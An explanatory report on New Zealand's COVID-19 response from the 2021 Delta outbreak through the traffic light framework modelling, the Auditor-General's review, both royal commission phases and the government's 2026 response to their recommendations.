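On 17 August 2021, testing found a case with no clear link to the border. It was the more infectious Delta variant. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* (Vattiato, Lustig and colleagues, 2023) put Delta's R0 at 6.0, compared with about 2.5 for the 2020 virus. *The role of the mathematical sciences in supporting the COVID-19 response* (McCaw and Plank, 2023) reported that only 19 per cent of the population had received two vaccine doses. Plank's team estimated that vaccination was cutting transmission by about 15 per cent, and that without a strict response the outbreak would probably overwhelm hospitals within weeks. The government put the whole country back into Level 4.

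A rough calculation shows why lockdown was less likely to work this time. In 2020, Level 4 had cut the average number of people each case infected from about 2.5 to 0.35. The same proportional cut would bring Delta's 6.0 down to 0.84, and the 15 per cent reduction from vaccination would lower it to 0.71. With five days between rounds of infection, 100 new cases per round would take about ten weeks to fall to one, compared with about three weeks in 2020. A fairly small drop in compliance could also push the average above 1.

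The lockdown kept most of the outbreak in Auckland but did not end it. The country had about 9,000 cases in four months, while the share of people aged 12 and over with two vaccine doses rose to 90 per cent. Blair, de Pasquale and colleagues (2022), in *The End of the Elimination Strategy*, concluded that socioeconomic and political factors had also helped make elimination unsustainable.

With an R0 of 6.0, the herd immunity threshold is 83 per cent. Vaccinating 90 per cent of eligible people was still not enough, because children under 12 were not eligible and some vaccinated people caught the virus and passed it on. The government therefore needed other controls. On 3 December 2021 it replaced the alert levels with the COVID-19 Protection Framework, which had three "traffic light" settings and required proof of vaccination at many venues. It hoped to limit illness without national lockdowns.

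Vattiato and colleagues call the new strategy mitigation, while *Improvements and Persisting Challenges in COVID-19 Response* calls it suppression. Like the mitigation of March 2020, it accepted continued spread as long as hospitals could cope, but most of the immunity was to come from vaccines.

### The traffic light model

Vattiato and colleagues modelled the framework in the second half of 2021 to inform the government's plans for reopening. They simulated a year in which 90 per cent of eligible people were vaccinated, 2,000 infections started in the community and another 5,000 arrived with travellers. They assumed the green, orange and red settings would cut transmission by 10, 20 and 30 per cent. They added a fourth setting, "emergency", a lockdown that would cut transmission by 60 per cent.

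In the model, testing finds 45 per cent of people with clear symptoms, on average four days after they fall ill. Contact tracers can find 70 per cent of the people infected by a confirmed case when the country has fewer than 100 new cases a day, and none of them when it has more.

The team compared three strategies. Under low and medium tolerance, the government changes the setting according to daily cases. Under high tolerance, it waits for hospital beds to fill.

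| | Low tolerance | Medium tolerance | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown begins at | 300 cases a day | 1,200 cases a day | 600 hospital beds in use |
| Most hospital beds in use | 130 | 470 | 650 |
| Hospital admissions in the year | 2,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Deaths in the year | 410 | 1,100 | 1,390 |
| Share of the year at red | 85% | 72% | 49% |
| Share of the year in lockdown | 15% | 5% | 6% |

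The model accounted for hospital capacity through its triggers, and the team did not compare the results with the number of hospital beds nationwide. On the Otago team's rough figures from March 2020, 650 beds would be about 4 per cent of all hospital beds in the country, most of which already held other patients.

Low tolerance cut admissions and deaths by almost two thirds compared with medium tolerance, but tripled the time in lockdown, from about 18 days to 55. High tolerance did not reduce the time in lockdown compared with medium tolerance. It allowed people to spend nearly half the year at green or orange instead of a quarter, but led to about 300 more deaths. The researchers said that modelling alone was not enough to choose between these outcomes.

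They also concluded that the country might need to keep lockdown as an option under all three strategies to avoid overwhelming the health system, although the framework was meant to avoid national lockdowns. But vaccination had made infection much less deadly, even though Delta was more severe. In the medium scenario, about 0.2 per cent of infected people died, less than a quarter of the rate that Binny and colleagues had estimated for the unvaccinated population of 2020.

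**Infected travellers** mattered much less than they had under elimination. Quadrupling their number made almost no difference to hospital admissions under the three strategies. The researchers explained this with a simple formula for a country that switches between loose and strict controls to hold infections at a chosen level:

share of time under strict controls = (R₁ − 1 + b/i) ÷ (R₁ − R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the average numbers of people each case infects under loose and strict controls, b is the number of infected travellers who arrive each day, and i is the number of new infections a day that the country will tolerate. If R₁ is 1.75 and R₂ is 0.75, the values James and colleagues used in March 2020, and no infected travellers arrive, the country spends 75 per cent of the time under strict controls. This rises to 85 per cent if b is a tenth of i, and to 100 per cent if b is a quarter of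 i. A country that tolerates 20 infections a day could therefore cope with at most five infected travellers a day, while one that tolerates 2,000 could cope with 500.

The model left out changes in people's behaviour, waning immunity and differences between communities. Vattiato and colleagues warned that the virus could hit Māori and Pacific communities harder than the national averages suggested. They also assumed that no new variant would appear, but Omicron began to spread in New Zealand in February 2022. It was more infectious and less severe, so the team had to change most of the inputs, and the scenario it had simulated for the year did not occur. The government dropped the framework in September 2022.

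### The Auditor-General on the first year

In *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response* (2022), John Ryan, the Auditor-General, examined how central government had coordinated the response in 2020. He did not assess policy decisions such as the border closure, the alert levels or the choice of elimination.

He wrote that New Zealand "could have – and should have – been better prepared" for a pandemic, although no plan could have prepared it fully. Some pandemic plans were outdated and confusing, and many people told his staff that the plans gave too little practical guidance. Nobody in central government made sure that agencies kept the plans up to date. Agencies had also not fully carried out recommendations from earlier pandemic exercises.

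The auditors found that the influenza plan had "limited applicability" to covid-19. Officials used it as a starting point and quickly adapted it, mostly with good results. But the new arrangements were not designed to last and caused confusion between agencies. One review found that agencies thought the system was "complicated to the point where they could not draw it".

The auditors were more positive about how officials had used evidence. They found that officials had drawn on a wide range of data, learned from other countries, and used scenario modelling, simulations and trials to test and improve the response. The auditors did not check whether the projections of March 2020 were sound or whether ministers had understood them.

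DPMC's *Second rapid review of the COVID-19 all-of-government response* (2023), written in 2020, had already advised officials to supplement elimination with a medium-term strategy. People interviewed for the review were strongly interested in one. Both phases of the royal commission later criticised the lack of a plan for what would follow elimination.

### The Royal Commission on 2020

The government set up a royal commission in December 2022. Tony Blakely, an epidemiologist, chaired the first phase with John Whitehead, a former head of the Treasury. Hekia Parata, a former minister, was also a commissioner until about November 2023. The commission drew on about 400 meetings and 13,000 submissions, and delivered its first-phase report in November 2024.

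The commissioners found that the health system had not been well prepared, but they supported elimination partly because it was "highly effective in preventing the health system from being overwhelmed", as Shepparton News quoted them. This was the reason Ardern had given for abandoning mitigation. The finding depends on what would have happened without elimination, which Gibson and others dispute, but hospitals never came under the pressure that ministers had feared in March 2020.

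They were less satisfied with how the government had explained its strategy. The Spinoff quoted their view that changes of strategy were "fuzzy and not always well-signalled". They had trouble dating both the beginning and the end of elimination.

The first report also called for New Zealand to keep up its modelling expertise between pandemics. Dion O'Neale, who had helped to lead the government's covid-19 modelling programme, welcomed this in the Science Media Centre's *Learning from NZ's response to Covid-19*. He said the commissioners wanted health, social and economic models as well as epidemic models, and wanted officials to use them for planning before an outbreak. Blakely had made a similar point at a briefing the day before the commission handed over the report. According to the Science Media Centre's *The Royal Commission on COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2024), he called "scenarios"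 a key word and said the country needed people in health and other agencies to model them in advance.

New commissioners, led by the lawyer Grant Illingworth, ran the second phase. It covered February 2021 to October 2022, so they did not reinvestigate the decisions of March and April 2020. But in the foreword to *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026), they called the initial response successful and wrote that elimination "achieved its goal of saving many lives". For social and economic outcomes, they relied on the first report's finding that New Zealand had done relatively well, "at least at first".

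### The Royal Commission on 2021 and 2022

The commissioners were more critical of the later period, although they found most decisions "considered and appropriate". They wrote that the strategy and its settings "weren't adapted early enough to deal with later variants of the virus", and that ministers had sometimes lacked information or not fully considered a decision's effects. The inquiry's first phase also found that the government had applied some vaccine requirements "too broadly" in this period and kept them for too long, the NZ Herald reported.

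The commissioners thought ministers had enough information about the main effects of the Auckland lockdown of late 2021 and had closely followed public health advice. But they thought a more structured review might have led ministers to consider a different strategy sooner. They also said ministers would have benefited from "clearer, more specific evidence about the effects of public health measures" (quoted in RNZ, 2026). Chris Hipkins, a former covid-19 minister, had already accepted criticism of that lockdown after the first report, saying "We lost the room in Auckland."

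Several of the recommendations concern strategy and modelling. Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, in *Covid-19 Inquiry*, set out the main ones:

- Governments should "explicitly present elimination strategies as temporary from the outset of a pandemic".
- The prime minister should look into a permanent strategy team in the Treasury or the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.
- That team should make sure that the country can start epidemic modelling quickly.
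- It should also improve estimates of how public health measures affect health, the economy, society and education.
- Officials should give ministers advice in a form that shows the trade-offs between these effects.
- A law or an independent board should require regular public reviews of the strategy.

The commissioners reasoned that elimination can prevent many deaths but is hard to end, so a government needs to plan how to end it and prepare the public. This also applies to 2020, when ministers expected to keep the border closed until there was a vaccine or treatment but had no detailed plan for reopening it.

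The Royal Commission also argued that more spending on data and modelling would allow "more granular analysis of key decisions and their impacts", so that governments could target restrictions more precisely. None of the March 2020 models could provide this kind of analysis. CovidSIM, for instance, used one setting to represent all kinds of contact reduction together.

### The modellers on their own role

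The government had no standing arrangement for modelling when covid-19 arrived. O'Neale said that, at first, much of the work was possible only through "ad hoc arrangements" and depended on people willing to give their time. In Australia, the health department brought in modellers in mid-January 2020. They could build on about 15 years of pandemic modelling, and had a simple model of covid-19 by the first week of February. The first Otago projections for New Zealand are dated 13 March.

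McCaw and Plank write that Te Pūnaha Matatini's results reached ministers through the chief science advisers to the prime minister and the Ministry of Health. They say the results helped to inform the border closure and the lockdown. These must have been the team's early figures, because its full report came later. By early 2021 a steering group from several agencies passed questions and results between modellers and officials, though the science advisers still played an important part.

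Independent review also started after the lockdown decision. Hendy proposed a review panel on 31 March, and it produced its first review on 8 April, according to Covid-19 Modelling Aotearoa's *Final Report* (2023). The reviewers said the team needed a model that took account of age, and asked whether the team had allowed enough for uncertain inputs. Both points apply to the report of 25 March, which used the same death rate for all ages. The panel wrote 36 reviews in three years.

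McCaw and Plank give clearer examples of modelling influencing decisions later in 2020. When a case with no known source appeared in Auckland on 11 August, their model estimated that 10 to 50 people were already infected, and the government immediately moved the city to Level 3. The outbreak reached 179 confirmed cases before it ended. In November the estimate for another case was only 4 to 20 infections, partly because genetic sequencing had suggested a link to a quarantine hotel. The government avoided a lockdown, and contact tracing ended the outbreak after six cases.

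Sometimes just setting up a model was useful. In 2021 the government asked modellers how quarantine-free travel from Australia would affect the risk of an outbreak. Australia had so little covid-19 that its travellers posed almost no risk. But while setting up the model, the modellers noticed a risk that nobody had considered. People from countries with far more infection would take the hotel quarantine places that Australian arrivals no longer needed, making the virus more likely to escape from quarantine.

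McCaw and Plank write that some officials treated models as "crystal balls", while others dismissed them because they relied on assumptions. The long-term scenarios were most useful for comparing policies, but journalists and sometimes decision-makers took them as predictions. McCaw and Plank think policymakers came to understand models much better over time. However, they are judging their own work and describe the article as a reflection on their experience, not a systematic review.

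**Economic modelling** was largely missing. The review panel brought in two economists, but only for one-off advice, and the main models estimated infections, hospital patients and deaths but not costs. In the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, health economist Paula Lorgelly argued for a single model that covers the virus, people's behaviour and the economy. She said it would allow "more mature conversations" about costs and benefits. Plank has since worked on *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025).

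**Māori and Pacific peoples** were not separate groups in the first models. A later model from O'Neale's group simulated contacts between people at home, work and school, and could give results by ethnicity. Research also showed that Māori were at higher risk than other people of the same age, which suggested that they should be eligible for the vaccine at a younger age. The government decided against this, and the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, ruled that the decision breached the Treaty of Waitangi. Clive Aspin, a Māori health researcher, said after the second report that Māori were among those who had "borne the brunt" of covid-19, and that the government had failed to act on expert advice.

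The third gap was **an exit plan**. In 2024, Plank called the choice of elimination "brave and effective", but said the plan for leaving it "needed to be much clearer and better communicated". His team had modelled ways to reopen, but only in 2021.

### The government's response

The second report came out on 10 March 2026. In a summary that day, *COVID-19 Inquiry released*, Simeon Brown (2026), health minister in the National-led government, said that restrictions were "initially balanced and appropriate" but lasted longer than public health advice recommended. Politicians on both sides had at times accused the inquiry of being politicised, according to *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (1News, 2026).

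The government responded formally on 29 July. Of the 63 recommendations from both phases, it accepted 21 in full, 36 "in principle", meaning with changes, and six in part. The commission had recommended a dedicated pandemic law, but the government decided to review the existing Health Act instead, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026).

Cabinet also agreed that in a future pandemic it would publish, within five working days, the advice behind any major decision affecting people's rights. In 2020, the public waited seven weeks for the A3 on mitigation and suppression that ministers noted on 18 March, and until July for the comparison of strategies from 4 April. Under the new rule, critics such as Mortlock could have examined the case for lockdown during the first week of lockdown.

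Baker and colleagues wanted the government to go further and decide in advance how infectious and severe a new disease must be for the border to close quickly. They would close it this way only in the most severe pandemics. Baker had argued for elimination since early 2020, so his continued support was to be expected, but the inquiry had also seen possible benefits, in its first phase, in keeping a very dangerous virus out altogether.

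Funding was a more immediate concern. When the first report came out in 2024, Baker pointed out that Te Whatu Ora had just announced major job cuts in public health and data. In July 2026 Plank told the Science Media Centre (2026) that the government now had to work out how to fund basic capabilities, including the data needed to run a pandemic response, "rather than kicking the can down the road".
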